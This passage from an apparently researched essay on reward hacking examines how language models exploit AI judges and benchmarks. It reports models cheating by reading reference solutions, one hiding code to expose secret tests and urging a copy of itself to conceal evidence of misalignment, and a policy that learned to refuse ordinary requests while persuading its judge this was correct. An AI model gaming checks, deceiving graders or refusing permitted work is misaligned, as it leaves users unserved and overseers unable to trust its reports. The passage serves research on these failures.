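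Larger networks could also help. In the Atari game, one flawed reward function rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, the true reward, although some agents found a bug that let them survive without moving. This case fits the honest-success argument.

Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" for network size, training time, finer control and better sensors, which merges pressure with capability. Their results suggest that the two can have different effects. When a reward in the Atari game gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training raised it at first and then lowered it. None of these agents was a language model and no model judged them, so the study gives reason to expect jumps with value judges but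 does not show how common they are.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a different kind of jump, without any change in capability. Language models played a series of text games containing a planted hack and remembered earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. The models gained experience, which is closer to pressure than to capability. Neither result requires an opposed goal, so a sudden change in behavior is poor evidence that a policy has become an adversary.

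### Hacking rates across model generations

If capability alone determined how often models hack, hacking rates would move steadily in one direction from each generation to the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts at agent tasks. Language models read the record of each attempt and confirmed a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had knowingly cheated in a way that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. The largest changes came on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Across the audit, the most common form of cheating was finding the reference solution in a project's version history.

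| Model, from older to newer | Tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise fits the prediction for causal failure, but the fall doesn't. The rise fits because later models found and used a route that earlier ones mostly left alone. Cheating may have fallen partly because newer models could more easily solve the tasks honestly. Of the 71 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, GPT-6 Astra passed at least 63 with no confirmed violation. But Sol might also have been able to solve many of them honestly, and the developers may have trained the newer models not to cheat. Luo and colleagues also caution that they did not equalize the models' access to project histories or the internet. The models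 therefore differ in capability, training and possibly the opportunity to cheat.

How often a model cheats also depends on its opportunities to do so. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another set of agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 13% of the tasks compared, rather than the 68% found on the earlier set. Cheating rates can also differ between developers' models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, used one 13.9% of the time.

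A more capable model can't cheat less on impossible tasks by solving more of them honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the less capable Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Mythos Preview's lower rates must therefore have another cause, most likely a change in training.

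All these rates come from tests graded by programs or fixed rules. They are mainly evidence about causal failure, and applying them to a judge of moral value is an inference. Evidence about adversarial failure is harder to find because it requires some insight into what the model was trying to do.

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest. On METR's standard setup, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. The cheating made Sol's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR estimated that Sol could complete half the time tasks that take humans about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

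METR also saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment of this kind requires some model of the overseer, one of the two conditions for adversarial failure. It doesn't establish the other, a lasting goal opposed to the developer's, since a model could hide its cheating simply to pass. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

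METR found it reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months later, had a rate of zero, which is the kind of drop METR warned about. Luo and colleagues' method offers some protection, since an agent that reads a solution from a project's history leaves the command in the record. But the record would also be clean if the model behaved well because it recognized the task as a test.

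## What better judges changed in training experiments

Most of the experiments on capability changed the policy and kept the judge fixed. A developer can also keep the policy and improve the judge. Researchers have tried this in training by using a larger model, letting the judge reason before it scores, training it to agree more closely with a trusted reference, and giving it a rubric. None of these is the same as giving the judge a better grasp of values, although they are easy to confuse with it.

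### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges under controlled conditions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a stronger model acted as the gold judge, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9, mainly on how well they followed the user's instructions and then on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

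Some of the smaller judges learned to give a score straight away. The others learned to reason first. They began by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning, then practiced with GRPO for a reward of

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. A judge that is off by one point loses about 1% of the reward, and one that is off by nine points loses all of it. In practice this second stage mostly taught the judges to keep to the required format.

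The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the results on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the hacking. KL penalties at four strengths, tested with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, made no real difference.

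When policies were trained against reasoning judges with 4B and 8B parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read about 100 replies from the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge and found that it no longer did what users asked. It declined ordinary requests and added text that made declining look correct. The gold judge gave these replies high scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have called the training a success. The judge had already been instructed to mark down anything crafted to earn a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions to target this particular trick, but it still worked.

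It also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public test in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3, both much stronger models, but only 39.1% on the hard technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared replies in pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the technical ones. The two Qwen policies trained against reasoning judges did much worse on the test, so the result depends partly on the policy.

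The policy trained against the reasoning judges had become nearly useless, which the researchers discovered by reading its outputs. Most over-optimization studies use the gold score in place of V, and judged by the gold score alone, the problem would have looked solved. Some of the slow early rise may reflect real improvement, since we can't tell from the scores when the deception took over.

The deception is best classed as causal. Declining a harmless request is a bad reply, and a model like gpt-oss-120b would very probably agree if given an accurate description of the exchange. It gave high scores because it accepted the reply's false account of the rules. There may also be an extremal element, since the replies were unlike anything a person would write. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the 8B policy had a goal of its own, although Liu and colleagues call its outputs adversarial.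 A sudden rise after hundreds of steps is what one would expect when a blind search finds something that works. The form is harder to determine for the non-reasoning judges. The benefit of size resembles the extremal pattern in Gao and colleagues' curves, but falling scores alone can't rule out a learned shortcut.

Reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, without first imitating the gold judge's reasoning, failed in the ordinary way, with the gold score falling. Imitation may pass on the gold judge's blind spots along with its skill, so that a policy that learns to fool the small judge also fools the large one. But GPT-4.1 was not involved in that imitation, so its failure must come from weaknesses that the models share more widely, as the correlated mistakes of judges from different companies suggest.

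### Agreement on fixed data

These judges differed little before training began. Liu and colleagues measured each one's agreement with the gold judge on 738 replies, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
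| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, imitating medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, imitating very short reasoning | 79.9 | Mostly low |

A developer choosing by agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, but the policies trained against it hacked it. The 4B judge that had imitated the gold judge and the 8B judge that hadn't scored nearly the same agreement, yet they led to opposite results. Longer reasoning helped. The most successful 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before scoring, compared with 200 for the medium one and 43 for the short one. But reasoning alone was not enough. Policies also hacked a 1.7B reasoning judge, though less severely than its non-reasoning counterpart.

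Agreement counts every mistake equally, including those no policy could exploit. It also leaves out mistakes that only optimization would find, as KataGo's record against ordinary opponents does.

Other studies that Gupta and Joshi describe also found only a loose connection between a judge's accuracy and how much the policy improved. One model-based checker was far more accurate than a rule-based one at classifying mathematics answers, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. A checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test, yet it trained better policies. Large differences in accuracy do matter. In one study, judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those with at least 92% improved it.

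Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar mismatch in process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. To test whether style affected the scores, they first reworded ordinary solutions without changing the mathematics. Scores from Skywork, a 7B model, fell by only 0.02 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model appeared to ignore style.

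They then trained a small Qwen policy with GRPO on competition problems, using the 1.5B version of Skywork as the judge. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never got past 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they reworded its solutions to new problems, again keeping the mathematics the same:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
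| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. That part of the failure is causal Goodhart, because the policy had learned a writing style that usually accompanies good reasoning. Given the accuracy results, better mathematics doesn't explain the other 57% either, and it is unclear which form of Goodhart's law does. The two style tests used different sizes of Skywork, so some of the difference between 0.02 and 0.169 may come from model size rather than training.

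A second judge in the same study, a 7B Qwen model, failed in a different way. It had been trained to find the first wrong step in a solution, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which earned a perfect reward with zero accuracy. This looks like extremal failure. Among genuine attempts, a solution with fewer wrong steps is usually better, but that no longer holds when the policy doesn't attempt the problem. The judge's score was in a sense correct, since a sentence that claims nothing contains no error, but the developers should have had it check for more than wrong steps.

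### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

A judge can therefore fail because it answers its question wrongly or because it was given the wrong question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to separate these two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also Liu and colleagues' gold judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but took no part in training.

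The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. Gupta and Joshi report the weak judge's error rates as shares of all verdicts, and the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the criteria. The judge therefore passed roughly 14% of the unmet criteria and failed roughly 27% of the met ones. J, the strength of the learning signal when errors are random, is then about 0.6 instead of the 0.83 calculated from the raw figures. Because J is still well above zero, random errors at these rates should have slowed learning without stopping it.

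To find out what happened instead, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the policy had just learned to satisfy, according to its own judge, and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ wₖnₖrₖ / Σ wₖnₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, nₖ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and rₖ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the panel unanimously rejects only the second. The exploitation rate is then 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%.

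Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Under the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science.

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was exploiting the judge more. If the policy earned 39 false credits and 61 real ones in one period, then 39 false and 21 real in a later one, the rate would rise from 39% to 65% only because real progress had slowed. But the weak judge's scores also kept rising while the panel's leveled off, and random errors can't produce that. Results on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, were similar. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

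The strong judge's steady rate is harder to interpret. Some of it must be regressional, because selecting verdicts that have just turned favorable also selects mistakes. The panel may also be wrong in some cases. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts on a separate set of replies, the strong judge scored 80.2 out of 100 for accuracy and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the panel was hardly a better authority than the judge it was checking. The weak judge scored 76.3, only about four points below the strong judge, yet its exploitation rate in training ended about three times as high.

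The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. A little over a third went to replies that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In about as many cases, the judge credited a claim or explanation that the reply did not contain. In the rest, it accepted text that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. Most of these mistakes are probably causal failure. In ordinary replies, text on the right topic tends to come with the right claim, and the policy learned to write the text without the claim. This classification is uncertain because the mix of mistakes barely changed during training. Longer replies may simply have given the judge more text that seemed to meet the criteria.

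On medical questions, larger policies exploited the weak judge about as much as smaller ones. The exploitation rate started near 39% for the 7B, 14B and 32B policies and rose by about 25 percentage points for each. The larger policies still gave better answers, according to the panel's scores. Each setting had only one run.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Consulting a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble they could detect without a judge. They found one in the probabilities the policy assigns to its own text.

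They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each test question. For each answer, they calculated how probable the policy found the text with the rubric in view and how probable it found the same text without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with the rubric in view. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would give with it. In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it gave no indication that training should stop.

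Stopping where the gap peaked had only a small practical benefit in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, it gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping where the training judge's score peaked. The gap would be a more useful stopping signal in a run that ended in collapse.

The method works because the policy could already meet many of the rubrics' criteria. The panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubrics and 0.25 when they didn't. Training against the weak judge never raised the score without rubrics above 0.38. A developer could try the same method with a value judge by replacing the rubric with a written constitution, but nobody has shown that this would work. The signal also misses anything the rubric leaves out, because it measures only how close the policy is to its own interpretation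 of the rubric.

### What the same models noticed without the rubric

The medical rubrics left out a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare answers from the policy trained against the strong judge with those from the untrained policy on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. A majority of the panel picked a clear winner both times on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those it preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it.

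The ratings that the panel gave without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. The researchers classified 90.2% of the rubrics' weight as rewarding answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% as depending on the answer being correct or on something being absent. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.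 The researchers caution that these are correlations, because they did not retrain the policy with different weights.

This is most likely an extremal failure, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Among short answers, one that covers more points is usually better, but the rubrics applied the same rule to answers nearly three times as long. It could also be a causal failure, if the policy learned to add relevant-sounding points without the knowledge that used to come with them. Testing best-of-n selection with the same rubrics would help distinguish the two, since a purely causal failure should disappear under that method.

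Whichever it was, the cause was not a lack of understanding. The panel could tell that an answer full of padding and errors was worse than a short, accurate one, but this ability had little effect on the reward because few of the rubric criteria called for it. A judge that understood medicine or people better would have applied the same criteria and given much the same scores.

The panel in the second comparison worked from what was in effect a different and better specification. Its instructions named the five qualities in the table, drew special attention to false claims, and stated that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The strong judge that supplied the reward was not on the panel, so the experiment doesn't prove that it would have noticed the harm. The harm was also smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by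 0.24 instead of 1.02.

With the rubrics unchanged, training against the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. (These figures differ slightly from those in the table because they come from a separate evaluation.) An optimist could reasonably conclude that the models can already identify what is wrong with the answers, and that a developer only has to prompt them to do so.

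But no policy in that study had trained against the open question. The judges in Liu and colleagues' main experiments had no rubric, only general instructions to consider how well a reply served the request, and policies learned to fool all of them. The two studies even share a model. When gpt-oss-120b scored whole replies as the gold judge, it gave high scores to replies that did nothing for the user. When it checked narrow criteria as the strong judge, the panel mostly agreed with it throughout training. Narrow criteria may leave a policy less room to argue its case. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and Mahmoud and colleagues' 7B run ended at step 475, while the sharp rise in Liu and colleagues' runs began after step 700. (A step in one study is also not the same amount of training as a step in the other.)

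### Whether any of these judges understood values better

Size probably improves value understanding, but a larger model also reads more carefully and knows more facts, so any of these could explain the delay seen with larger judges. Reasoning gives a judge more time to apply whatever values it has. Agreement with a gold judge measures resemblance to another model, including its mistakes. A rubric specifies what the judge should look for, and the 14B judge that received one agreed more closely with the gold judge but was no harder to hack. The strong medical judge was mainly better at reading, specifically at checking whether a reply actually contained what a criterion required.

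The panel's verdicts without the rubrics come closest to value judgments, since weighing completeness against accuracy requires deciding what matters. But the panel was still judging the quality of medical answers, which is different from deciding whether the woman who asks about lending her savings deserves a blunt reply or a gentle one.

None of these experiments directly varied a judge's moral understanding. Khursheed and colleagues trained a policy on rules about harm and honesty, but they used only one judge. Gupta and Joshi don't describe such an experiment either, though their survey covers errors in automatic checking, and work on moral judgment could easily fall outside it. Any claim about whether a judge with better values would make training safer must therefore be inferred from experiments with judges of quality and correctness.

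The failures seem more likely than the successes to carry over to a value judge. A value judge also reads text that the policy wrote, so it is exposed to false accounts of the circumstances and to a writing style that usually accompanies care. A written constitution can omit things, just as a medical rubric can. But the strong judge's steady exploitation rate depended on criteria such as whether an answer listed three symptoms. It is much harder to check whether a reply respects the user's freedom to decide for herself, and competent judges might disagree in good faith.

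Valuing honesty helps a judge penalize only the lies it detects, and detection depends on its facts and its robustness. Deceiving the judge is itself dishonest, so a value judge that detects the deception should give the reply a very low score, which could be an advantage over a judge of quality. The gold judge already had instructions to rank honest execution of the request first and to treat any attempt to win a high score by trickery as a mark of very poor quality, but they failed because it didn't recognize the trick.

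A direct test would need two judges that differ in moral understanding and little else. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of a model to make a particular moral mistake, such as treating agreement as kindness, then confirm that the copy and the original are equally good at checking facts and spotting known tricks. They would train the same policy against each judge, once with tools for checking the policy's claims and once without, and have people score the replies early and late in training. If moral understanding protects the policy, the one trained against the original judge should score higher throughout. If exploitable errors matter more, both policies should end up about equally bad without the tools, even if their early scores were far apart. The design is limited because it is easier to damage a model's moral judgment than to improve it. The experiment would therefore measure how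 much a worse judge harms the policy, leaving open how much a judge better than today's would improve it.
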